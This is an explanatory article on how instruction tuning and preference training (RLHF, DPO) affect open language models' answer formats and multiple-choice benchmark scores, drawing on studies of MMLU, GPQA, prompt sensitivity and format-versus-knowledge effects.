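# How instruction tuning and RLHF shape the way open language models follow formats and answer multiple-choice questions

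## Base models, tuned models and multiple-choice tests

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are stages in training large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. They follow pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives. The later stages make it answer questions, usually in the form the user asks for.

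That form matters in testing because researchers measure much of models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where the expected answer is often a single letter, and a model can have the knowledge without producing the letter. The problem is easiest to study in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for download. Anyone can run such a model and read the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text, which many commercial services do not disclose.

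### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.3 tokens per English word and around seven per Bengali word in the prompts given to ten open-weight models.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Modern models are pretrained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning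 from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

Here is a question an evaluator might put to a model, as plain text:

```
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

In an invented example, a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.60 as the next token, A 0.10, C 0.05 and D 0.02. The remaining 0.23 is spread over all the other tokens, such as a line break or the word "The". So the probabilities of the four letters need not add up to 1, and a model can rank B first among the letters even when most of the probability is on other tokens.

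The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products soon become too small for a computer to handle comfortably, so evaluators take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

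Each term is a log-probability, which is zero for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. In the example, B has a log-probability of −0.51 and D has one of −3.91 (using natural logarithms). If "Carbon dioxide" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the phrase has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.11 = −0.80. Extra tokens can only lower the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage when an evaluator compares whole phrases.

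### Base models and instruct models

A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained on instructions or preferences. Its output depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though the line came from an exam paper. In the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, the same question is followed by more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

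A base model might continue the photosynthesis question in the same range of ways. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model is likely to write a letter, because quizzes on the web often put one there, but it may then continue with a second question and a third. Without that last line, it might add a fifth option or begin an essay on how leaves work. None of these outputs is a malfunction, because each could plausibly come next in some document.

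An instruct model, one that has been through instruction tuning and usually further training, would be more likely to write "The correct answer is B" and stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert shows how two real models completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models named the right president, but a reader or marking program would need to trim the base model's reply before using it.

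Evaluators got base models to answer in the expected format by putting solved examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. If a prompt contains five questions, each followed by the letter of its answer, the model is likely to follow a sixth question with a letter too. Evaluators usually included three to eight examples or more, according to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. By early 2025, most evaluators of instruct models had dropped the examples and asked only the question.

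Instruction tuning can also interfere with the old few-shot method. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang gave a common set of few-shot prompts to models of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in complete sentences despite the single-letter examples, so they had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." A base model of the time would probably have copied the pattern, because it would have had little besides the examples to indicate the format.

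The training that makes the difference, known collectively as post-training, usually runs in a set order:

- Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response.
- Preference training moves the model towards the responses people prefer, either by RLHF, which uses a learned model of those preferences, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without one.
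- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a program check each response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution, and rewards the model accordingly.

In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment, though in practice later stages also teach form. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), a Qwen model often finished its solution to a maths problem and then began writing a new user turn, which broke the scoring program and sharply lowered the model's measured accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the model gave one answer in the required layout and stopped.

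The difference between base and instruct models has also narrowed somewhat. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible because developers now use better data mixtures and add a "midtraining" phase towards the end of pretraining. A recent base model may therefore answer a bare question more readily than the GPT-3 examples suggest.

### The chat template

An instruct model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that shows who is speaking, marks the text as a conversation. Inside a template, the photosynthesis question becomes a longer sequence: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question and its four options, a marker that closes the turn and, in most templates, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The prompt ends there, and whatever the model writes next is its answer. The software stops when the model produces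 its own closing marker.

Developers usually store conversations as a model-neutral list of messages, each with a role and a text, and a template supplied with the model turns the list into tokens. Lambert's lecture *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling* shows both forms, with templates from several model families. The tokens that mark each turn can differ even between models built on the same base, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares these two and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Without the marker for the assistant's turn, a model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it.

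These markers mean little to a model that has not trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompts came in chat format. The researchers had to give it plain text that began with "Answer the following question", while the instruct version kept the chat template. They acknowledge that their comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Most comparisons between base and instruct models have the same problem. An evaluator can give both models the same plain text, which is not what the instruct model trained on, or give each model its own format, so that the prompt differs as well as the training.

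Whether a test uses the chat template often depends on a setting. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the answers, the user turns on the template with a command-line option, according to the program's *Chat Templates* page.

### MMLU and GPQA

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare different models. Two multiple-choice benchmarks appear throughout the research on answer formats.

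*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the multiple-choice test known as MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the questions from freely available sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would get about 89.8%. The largest GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% with five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. Smaller versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

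The scoring method matters as much as the scores. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" ended every GPT-3 prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the next token. This rule always produces an answer, because one of the four letters always ranks highest. UnifiedQA, a smaller model already trained on question answering, wrote out its answer, and the paper matched it to the option with the most words in common. UnifiedQA scored 48.9%. Even the original paper therefore compared two kinds of model under two scoring rules, though UnifiedQA's earlier training is a likelier reason for its lead than the difference in rules.

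GPQA is smaller and much harder. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending more than half an hour online on average. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

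Strong models have since saturated both MMLU and GPQA, scoring so close to the ceiling that the tests hardly separate them. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 already had reported scores of 86.8% and 86.4% in the comparison by Mai and Liang. MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, is also saturated, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 90.1% according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. The final table on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%. Kimi K3, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, has 92.93%, a difference of about five questions. Scores reach 100% on few benchmarks, partly because some of the official answers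 are wrong.

Scores further down the same table vary widely, and some are odd. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 34.85%, well below the older Mistral Small 3.1 at 44.19%. Laguna M.1 scored 27.02%, barely above guessing, while Laguna XS.2 scored 55.05%. The lower-scoring models may be worse at science, but a marking program that could not find many of their answers would produce the same percentages.

### What a wrong mark can mean

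A model may be marked wrong on a multiple-choice question because it lacks the knowledge, because it doesn't follow the format, or because the scorer fails to read its answer. Suppose an evaluator asks for a single letter in reply to the photosynthesis question. A model that replies with the wrong letter, "D", appears to lack the knowledge. If it instead writes "Plants absorb carbon dioxide and release oxygen", its answer is right but not in the requested format.

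Scorer errors are harder to spot. Vals AI asks models to finish with "The correct answer is (insert answer here)" and searches the response for a few fixed patterns, all of which, as printed, require a letter in parentheses. A model could reasonably respond with "The correct answer is B", which matches none of them. Such misses are probably uncommon in this test, because the options are labeled (A), (B) and so on, and models tend to copy that format.

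Bhowmik and colleagues measured how much a score can depend on the form of the answer. They tested their ten open-weight instruct models on eight benchmarks in English and Bengali and asked for answers in the form "Correct Answer: [option]". They scored every response both by exact match, which accepted only responses that began with the expected answer, and with a GPT-based judge, which checked for the right meaning regardless of wording. They also counted the responses that did not begin with a valid option.

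| Model, English questions | Exact match | Judge | No valid option at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.170 | 0.627 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.458 | 0.935 | 0.494 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.885 | 0.843 | 0.007 |

DeepSeek-R1 70B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, ranked first of the ten models in English by the judge's scores but second worst by exact match. Its exact-match score was higher in Bengali (0.638) than in English, while its judge score was higher in English. The judge's scoring also has errors. It gave Llama 3.1 70B less credit than exact match did, and the researchers found it unreliable on one of the eight benchmarks. But errors of that size cannot explain a gap of more than 0.45 between the two methods.

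Whether a badly formatted answer should be marked wrong is debatable. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the researchers told models to put the final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical markup. They could extract no answer from 97.99% of the Korean responses of Google's Gemma-3-4B-It, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. They counted these failures as errors because they considered following an instruction in Korean part of being able to use Korean. That is reasonable if the score is meant to predict how well the model will serve someone who needs the box, but the score is nearly worthless as a measure of what the model knows about the subject of the questions.

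Many published scores do not distinguish wrong answers from badly formatted ones. The scoring program in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) follows the common practice of marking a response wrong whenever it finds no answer, although a manual check of 200 responses found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) also sorts errors by cause, with a separate category for correct answers in the wrong form. However, each error gets only one label and format has the lowest priority, so a response that is both mistaken and badly formatted counts only as mistaken.

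## How supervised instruction tuning teaches a model the answer format

### The training loss

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but only the response in each training pair counts towards the training signal. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

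L = − Σᵢ δᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the example, and δᵢ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. This is a cross-entropy loss with the prompt masked. The model still conditions on the question when it predicts each response token, but it is not trained to generate questions.

Suppose a training pair consists of the photosynthesis question and the response "B", followed by the marker that closes the assistant's turn. In the invented example, the model gave B a probability of 0.60, which adds −log 0.60 = 0.51 to the loss. Quizzes on the web usually go on to another question, so the model might give the closing marker a probability of only 0.05. That would add 3.00, so most of the loss on this pair would come from the low probability of stopping after the answer.

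The loss on the letter has two parts as well. The four letters together had a probability of 0.77, and B had 78% of that share, so:

−log 0.60 = −log 0.77 − log 0.78 = 0.26 + 0.25

The first term depends only on format, meaning whether the response begins with a permitted letter, while the second depends on whether the model picks the correct letter.

An update moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The slope is −0.40 for B, 0.10 for A, 0.05 for C and 0.02 for D, with the remaining 0.23 spread over all other tokens. The step therefore tends to raise the score of B and lower the scores of the other tokens, including the wrong letters, the line break and the word "The".

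If the correct letter in the next training pair is D, the content part of the update raises the probability of D, while the format part again shifts probability from other openings to the letters. The format part works in the same direction for every multiple-choice pair, which helps explain why models learn the format from so few examples.

### Turning datasets into instructions

Early instruction tuning took its pairs of prompts and answers from existing research datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) collected 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template is a fixed wording with gaps for the data. For instance, a set of labelled film reviews can become prompts to classify each review as positive or negative. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by having the model write a review instead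 of classifying one.

The researchers trained a 137-billion-parameter Google base model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. They grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by task type and left the whole cluster being tested out of training, so a model tested on translation had trained on no translation data.

For classification tasks, the prompt also had to specify which words counted as an answer. Earlier evaluators had compared the probabilities of, for example, "yes" and "no". But a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which lowers the probability of "yes" itself. Wei and colleagues therefore ended each classification prompt with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. As a result, FLAN was trained on many prompts that resemble multiple-choice questions, each followed by one of the listed options and nothing else.

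Without any solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It gained little on tasks where an instruction was redundant. It beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, which mostly ask for the end of an unfinished sentence. Instruction tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the tasks left out of training, possibly because the training tasks took up all their capacity. Several later studies found large gains in much smaller models, so this result is not a general rule.

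*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) applied the same idea to T0, a model that often outperformed others many times its size. Its experiments suggested that including many diverse prompts helps. The researchers released both the model and their collection of prompts.

### How much of the gain is format

A model that has learned to reply with a permitted label will score higher even if it understands the task no better. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tried to measure how much of the improvement from instruction tuning this accounts for. They tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. For the classification tasks, they recorded format correctness (the share of responses that were one of the permitted labels) and exact match (the share that were the right label).

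Kung and Peng found that tuning a model on one instance per task raised its format correctness from 27% to 97% and its exact match from 12.78% to 43%. A baseline that picks a permitted label at random scored 42.6% exact match, so guessing in the right format would be enough to produce almost all of that gain. With 200 instances per task, the tuned model's exact match rose to 52%, and guessing would be enough to produce about three quarters of the total gain.

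Dividing exact match by format correctness gives a rough estimate of the share of properly formatted answers that were right. This share was about 47% before tuning and 44% after one instance per task. The small drop means little because the figures are averages over different tasks, but there is no sign that the first training instances improved the model's choice of label. The further rise to 52% is harder to attribute to format, which was already nearly perfect.

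In a second set of experiments, Kung and Peng altered the instructions. Each prompt in the collection normally contains a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. They cut the definitions of classification tasks down to a list of the permitted labels and removed the definitions of other tasks. Models trained and tested on these simplified prompts did almost as well as models given the full definitions. In another version, the worked examples had the correct form but wrong answers. Training with these "delusive" examples did almost no harm with up to 50 instances per task, although wrong examples in the test prompts lowered scores.

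They also compared their model with T0. On the classification tasks, T0 scored 34.03%, below random guessing, because only 64.61% of its responses were permitted labels. When the researchers restricted both models to those labels, T0 rose to 51.31% and overtook their own model, which scored 47.12%, so the original ranking had depended on format.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their model did substantially worse when they trained it on inputs and outputs without instructions. The tests may partly explain the disagreement, because that model was first given instructions during evaluation, whereas Kung and Peng used similar prompts in training and testing. But Wei and colleagues also trained and tested a version with only the dataset's name in place of an instruction, and it too did much worse than FLAN. FLAN was almost 180 times larger than Kung and Peng's T5 model, and larger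 models may benefit more from instructions.

The effect of simplifying task definitions also depends on the type of task. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruct model, on full and simplified definitions without further training. With the simplified definitions, it scored 3.4 points lower on classification tasks and 9.6 points lower on tasks with free-form answers. A list of labels conveys much of what a classification task requires, but there is no such list for a summary or a translation. Their findings are therefore most convincing for tests with a few fixed answers, such as multiple choice.

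### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If one example per task is enough to teach the format, perhaps instruction tuning adds little else. *LIMA* (2023) proposed a general version of this idea, now known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The evidence came from a model tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Its responses tended to be better than those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as much data, and were at least as good as Google Bard's 58% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude generally did better than the LIMA model.

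Later research supports parts of the hypothesis. According to the literature review in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and trying to add new facts at this stage makes models more likely to state falsehoods.

In a more direct test, which they call response tuning, An and colleagues removed the instructions from three training sets and trained four base models on the responses alone. The models learned what an assistant's reply looks like but never saw which reply belonged to which request. At test time they received ordinary instructions, and human raters judged their replies.

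Raters found 95% of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's replies unacceptable. After the model was trained on only the responses in the Alpaca dataset, without the instructions (response tuning), 97% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 99% after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. With the two other datasets, about 87% were acceptable after response tuning and 93% to 96% after instruction tuning. The base model must already have been able to connect a request with a suitable reply, presumably because web text contains so many questions followed by answers.

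Pairing instructions with responses still had some effect. In direct comparisons of the two Alpaca-trained models, raters preferred the instruction-tuned one in 16% of cases and the response-tuned one in 4%, and called the rest a tie. An and colleagues read the losing replies and found that the winning reply often had a format better suited to the request. This could matter much more on an exam that requires a single letter than in open conversation.

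Both kinds of tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, from 63.36% to 59.83% after instruction tuning on Alpaca and to 56.87% after response tuning. This fits the claim that tuning adds little knowledge, but if tuning only brought out what the model already knew, the score should not have fallen.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared instruction tuning with in-context learning, the ability that few-shot prompting relies on. They instruction-tuned 90 models based on Llama 2 and Mistral with FLAN-style data, then tested the tuned models without examples in the prompt and the base models with them. They accepted correct answers in different wordings so that format would not distort the comparison. The tuned models' performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of their base models, and the researchers conclude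 that pretraining data limits both. The correlation is not enough to support that conclusion, because some tasks may be hard for any model of this size. The types of task in the tuning data also affected the results.

Much of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert argue that if a model already had a capability, a little tuning should bring out all of it, whereas on many tasks performance keeps rising with more training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer with a definition that makes the claim measurable:

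C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to the model's parameters θ

The program can contain anything that adapts the model, such as a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or changes to the parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

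For three open-weight models, the researchers looked for short programs that would produce good results in mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in a standard image dataset, was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance out of a pretrained model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Both sides can find support in these results, because a base model needs only a little information to achieve most of its best performance but much more to achieve all of it.

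The hypothesis looks weakest for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. The evidence for the hypothesis is good at the other extreme, where the model only has to write a single letter in the expected place.

### Dependence on the training wording

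The training loss does not distinguish between the meaning of an instruction and its wording. If every training prompt that asks for an answer letter ends with the same phrase, the model can lower its loss by linking letters to that phrase, and nothing in the data corrects this link. The model may then fail to give a letter when a user asks for one in different words.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, showed how large this effect could be. They tuned a T5 model on a collection in which each prompt has a full task definition followed by worked examples, then tested it on four collections with other layouts, some as brief as "Summarize:". Average exact match was 4.6%, but it rose to 36.3% when GPT-3.5 rewrote the test prompts in the training layout. Simple hand-written conversion rules raised it to 34.3%. The converted prompts could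 include worked examples that the originals lacked, so some of the improvement probably came from the examples rather than the familiar layout.

Yet training on one wording does not always make a model depend on it. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned instruct models on a single task, deciding whether a passage answers a search query, with one fixed instruction. Choi then tested each model with ten other phrasings and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation, across those ten, of a score that rates ranking quality from 0 to 1.

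Before this training, the scores of Qwen3 1.7B ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the phrasing. Training cut its sensitivity to phrasing from 0.0905 to 0.0265 with a short instruction and to 0.0299 with a more detailed one. Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% across the 1.7B and 4B models. The 8B model started with a much lower sensitivity of 0.0126, which fell to 0.0086 with the short instruction and rose to 0.0189 with the detailed one. Neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two was. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

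*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers used a single template to train 12 models to produce numbers that follow a stated probability distribution. The improvement persisted with every rewording of the prompt, including one that began with an unrelated sentence about the weather and one that gave the details in JSON. The JSON version was noticeably harder for the smallest Qwen models.

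These results are compatible with those of Liang and colleagues, who changed both the task and the layout between training and testing. The two 2026 studies kept the same task and used fairly mild rewordings. Training on a single wording can apparently be enough for a model that will do one known task, but benchmarks usually contain new questions in a layout chosen without regard to any model's training data.

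The scoring method also affects such measurements. On a second task, about product searches, Choi let Qwen3 8B write its answer and found that sensitivity rose after training, from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 depending on the instruction. When he instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity started at 0.0136 and either fell to 0.0119 or rose slightly to 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so badly formatted answers cannot explain the difference.

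### Training on many wordings

An obvious remedy is to vary the wording during training, as FLAN and T0 did. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested how well this works on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 from unseen tasks, using several human-written templates for each. Their main score, Rouge-L, measures the overlap between a response and the reference answer from 0 to 1.

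Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.051 as a base model, 0.192 with four solved examples in the prompt and 0.479 after tuning on one template per dataset. The untuned Llama models mostly failed to follow the format, so much of this gain again comes from learning to follow it. Qwen3 8B started at 0.434 and reached 0.660 with examples, slightly above its 0.634 after single-template tuning. The best training on several templates raised its score to 0.673.

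Training on several templates helped most on the test templates where the model had scored worst. When the template varied between batches but not within a batch (the group of examples behind one update), the score of Llama 3.2 1B on its worst test template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and that of Qwen3 0.6B rose from 0.308 to 0.449. Extra training on a single template did not match these gains. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, several of the multi-template methods lowered the score on the worst template. Two more elaborate methods, which penalize the model for treating equivalent prompts differently, were rarely better than simply varying the templates. With every method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of average performance.

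One reason may be that different wordings change the parameters in different directions. The researchers computed a separate update for each wording of the same examples and found that, for 57% to 64% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced updates of opposite sign. Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a longer master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. The updates conflicted most in the model's early layers, which are closest to the surface form of the text.

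Putting all the wordings of an example into one batch worked poorly in both the paper and the thesis. In the paper, using one template per batch worked best. In the thesis, which used a somewhat different selection of templates for training, shuffling everything together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. The choice of method probably matters less than having several templates. In the thesis, scores generally rose with the number of templates, though each new one added less than the last.

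Sadrieh also found that there is often no best wording. Averaging over the whole dataset removed, on average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst wording of an individual question, because a wording that helped with one question hurt with another. Tuning had taught the models the answer format, and they used it consistently in the outputs he inspected by hand. But for the hardest cases in one two-option test, the wording still changed which option they chose.

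### Training on several question formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, varied the type of question as well as the wording. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions with the same content. They used language models to write and check three phrasings of each, and counted a question as solved in a format if the tested model got at least two of the three right.

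They then trained GLM4-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, on different mixtures and tested it on questions held out from training. The last column gives the share of questions the model solved in all four formats.

| Further training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
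| Random 30% of questions in four formats, rest multiple choice | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both runs used the same number of training instances. Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by more than 5 points, but did not improve the open-question score and slightly lowered the fill-in score. An evaluator who saw only the first column would have concluded that the model had learned more about the subjects. Training with 30% of the questions in all four formats raised the multiple-choice score a little less, but also raised the other scores.

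Some of the increase in the last column reflects better answers to open questions, since a model that fails the open version cannot solve all four. But full multi-format training also made the model more consistent. Among questions it could answer in open form, the share it solved in all four versions rose from 45% before training to 57% after. Training on multiple choice alone left this share almost unchanged.

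Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern. It solved 6.7% of questions in all four formats before training, 13.4% after full multi-format training, and only 6.8% after training on multiple choice alone. Model size made a bigger difference than either kind of training. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% in all four formats before this training and 31.1% after it.

The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar material. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult reasoning tasks, full multi-format training raised GLM4-9B's score by 0.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false questions. Training only on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by 1.7 points and the true/false score by 0.5, but lowered the open-question score by 1.1.

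## How preference training changes a model's answers and its confidence

Instruction tuning raises the probability of one good response per prompt, but its training pairs don't indicate which of two acceptable responses is better. Preference training uses that comparison. For the photosynthesis question, "B" and "The correct answer is B, because plants absorb carbon dioxide" are both right, but people comparing them may prefer the second. Training towards their preferences can change how a model begins its answer. It can also change how much probability the model assigns to its most likely option, even if the model learns nothing about plants.

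### From preference pairs to a reward

In RLHF, the instruction-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and human raters choose the one they prefer. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these numbers into predictions about raters. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, give it as:

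P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is 1 higher than the other's, and 88% if it is 2 higher. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This is the same kind of loss as in instruction tuning, except that the network predicts a rater's choice instead of the next token.

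The formula assumes that all raters share a single scale of quality, but raters often disagree. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report a disagreement rate of 37% in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. If some raters want a bare letter and others want an explanation, the reward model learns one compromise between them, weighted towards the more common preference.

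### Maximising reward minus a penalty

In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. If reward were the only goal, the model would do best by putting all the probability on the single highest-scoring response. The reward model also only approximates what people like. Raheja and Pochhi describe how its score can keep rising during training while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls.

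Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned model they started from. For each prompt, training maximises:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref)

Here P is the model being trained and P_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] over the responses that P generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

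This problem has an exact solution:

P_opt(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, solve the equation for r(x, y) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes:

β log Z(x) − β × KL(P ‖ P_opt)

The first term does not depend on P, and the second is zero only if P equals P_opt.

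The tuned probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. For any two other responses, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(reward difference/β). When β is small, even a small difference in reward changes this ratio a lot.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives:

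r(x, y) = β log[P_opt(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it covers every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and since both responses answer the same prompt, the terms with Z(x) cancel. That leaves a loss that contains only probabilities from the two language models:

L = −log σ(β log[P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)])

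At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss does not set a target for either probability.

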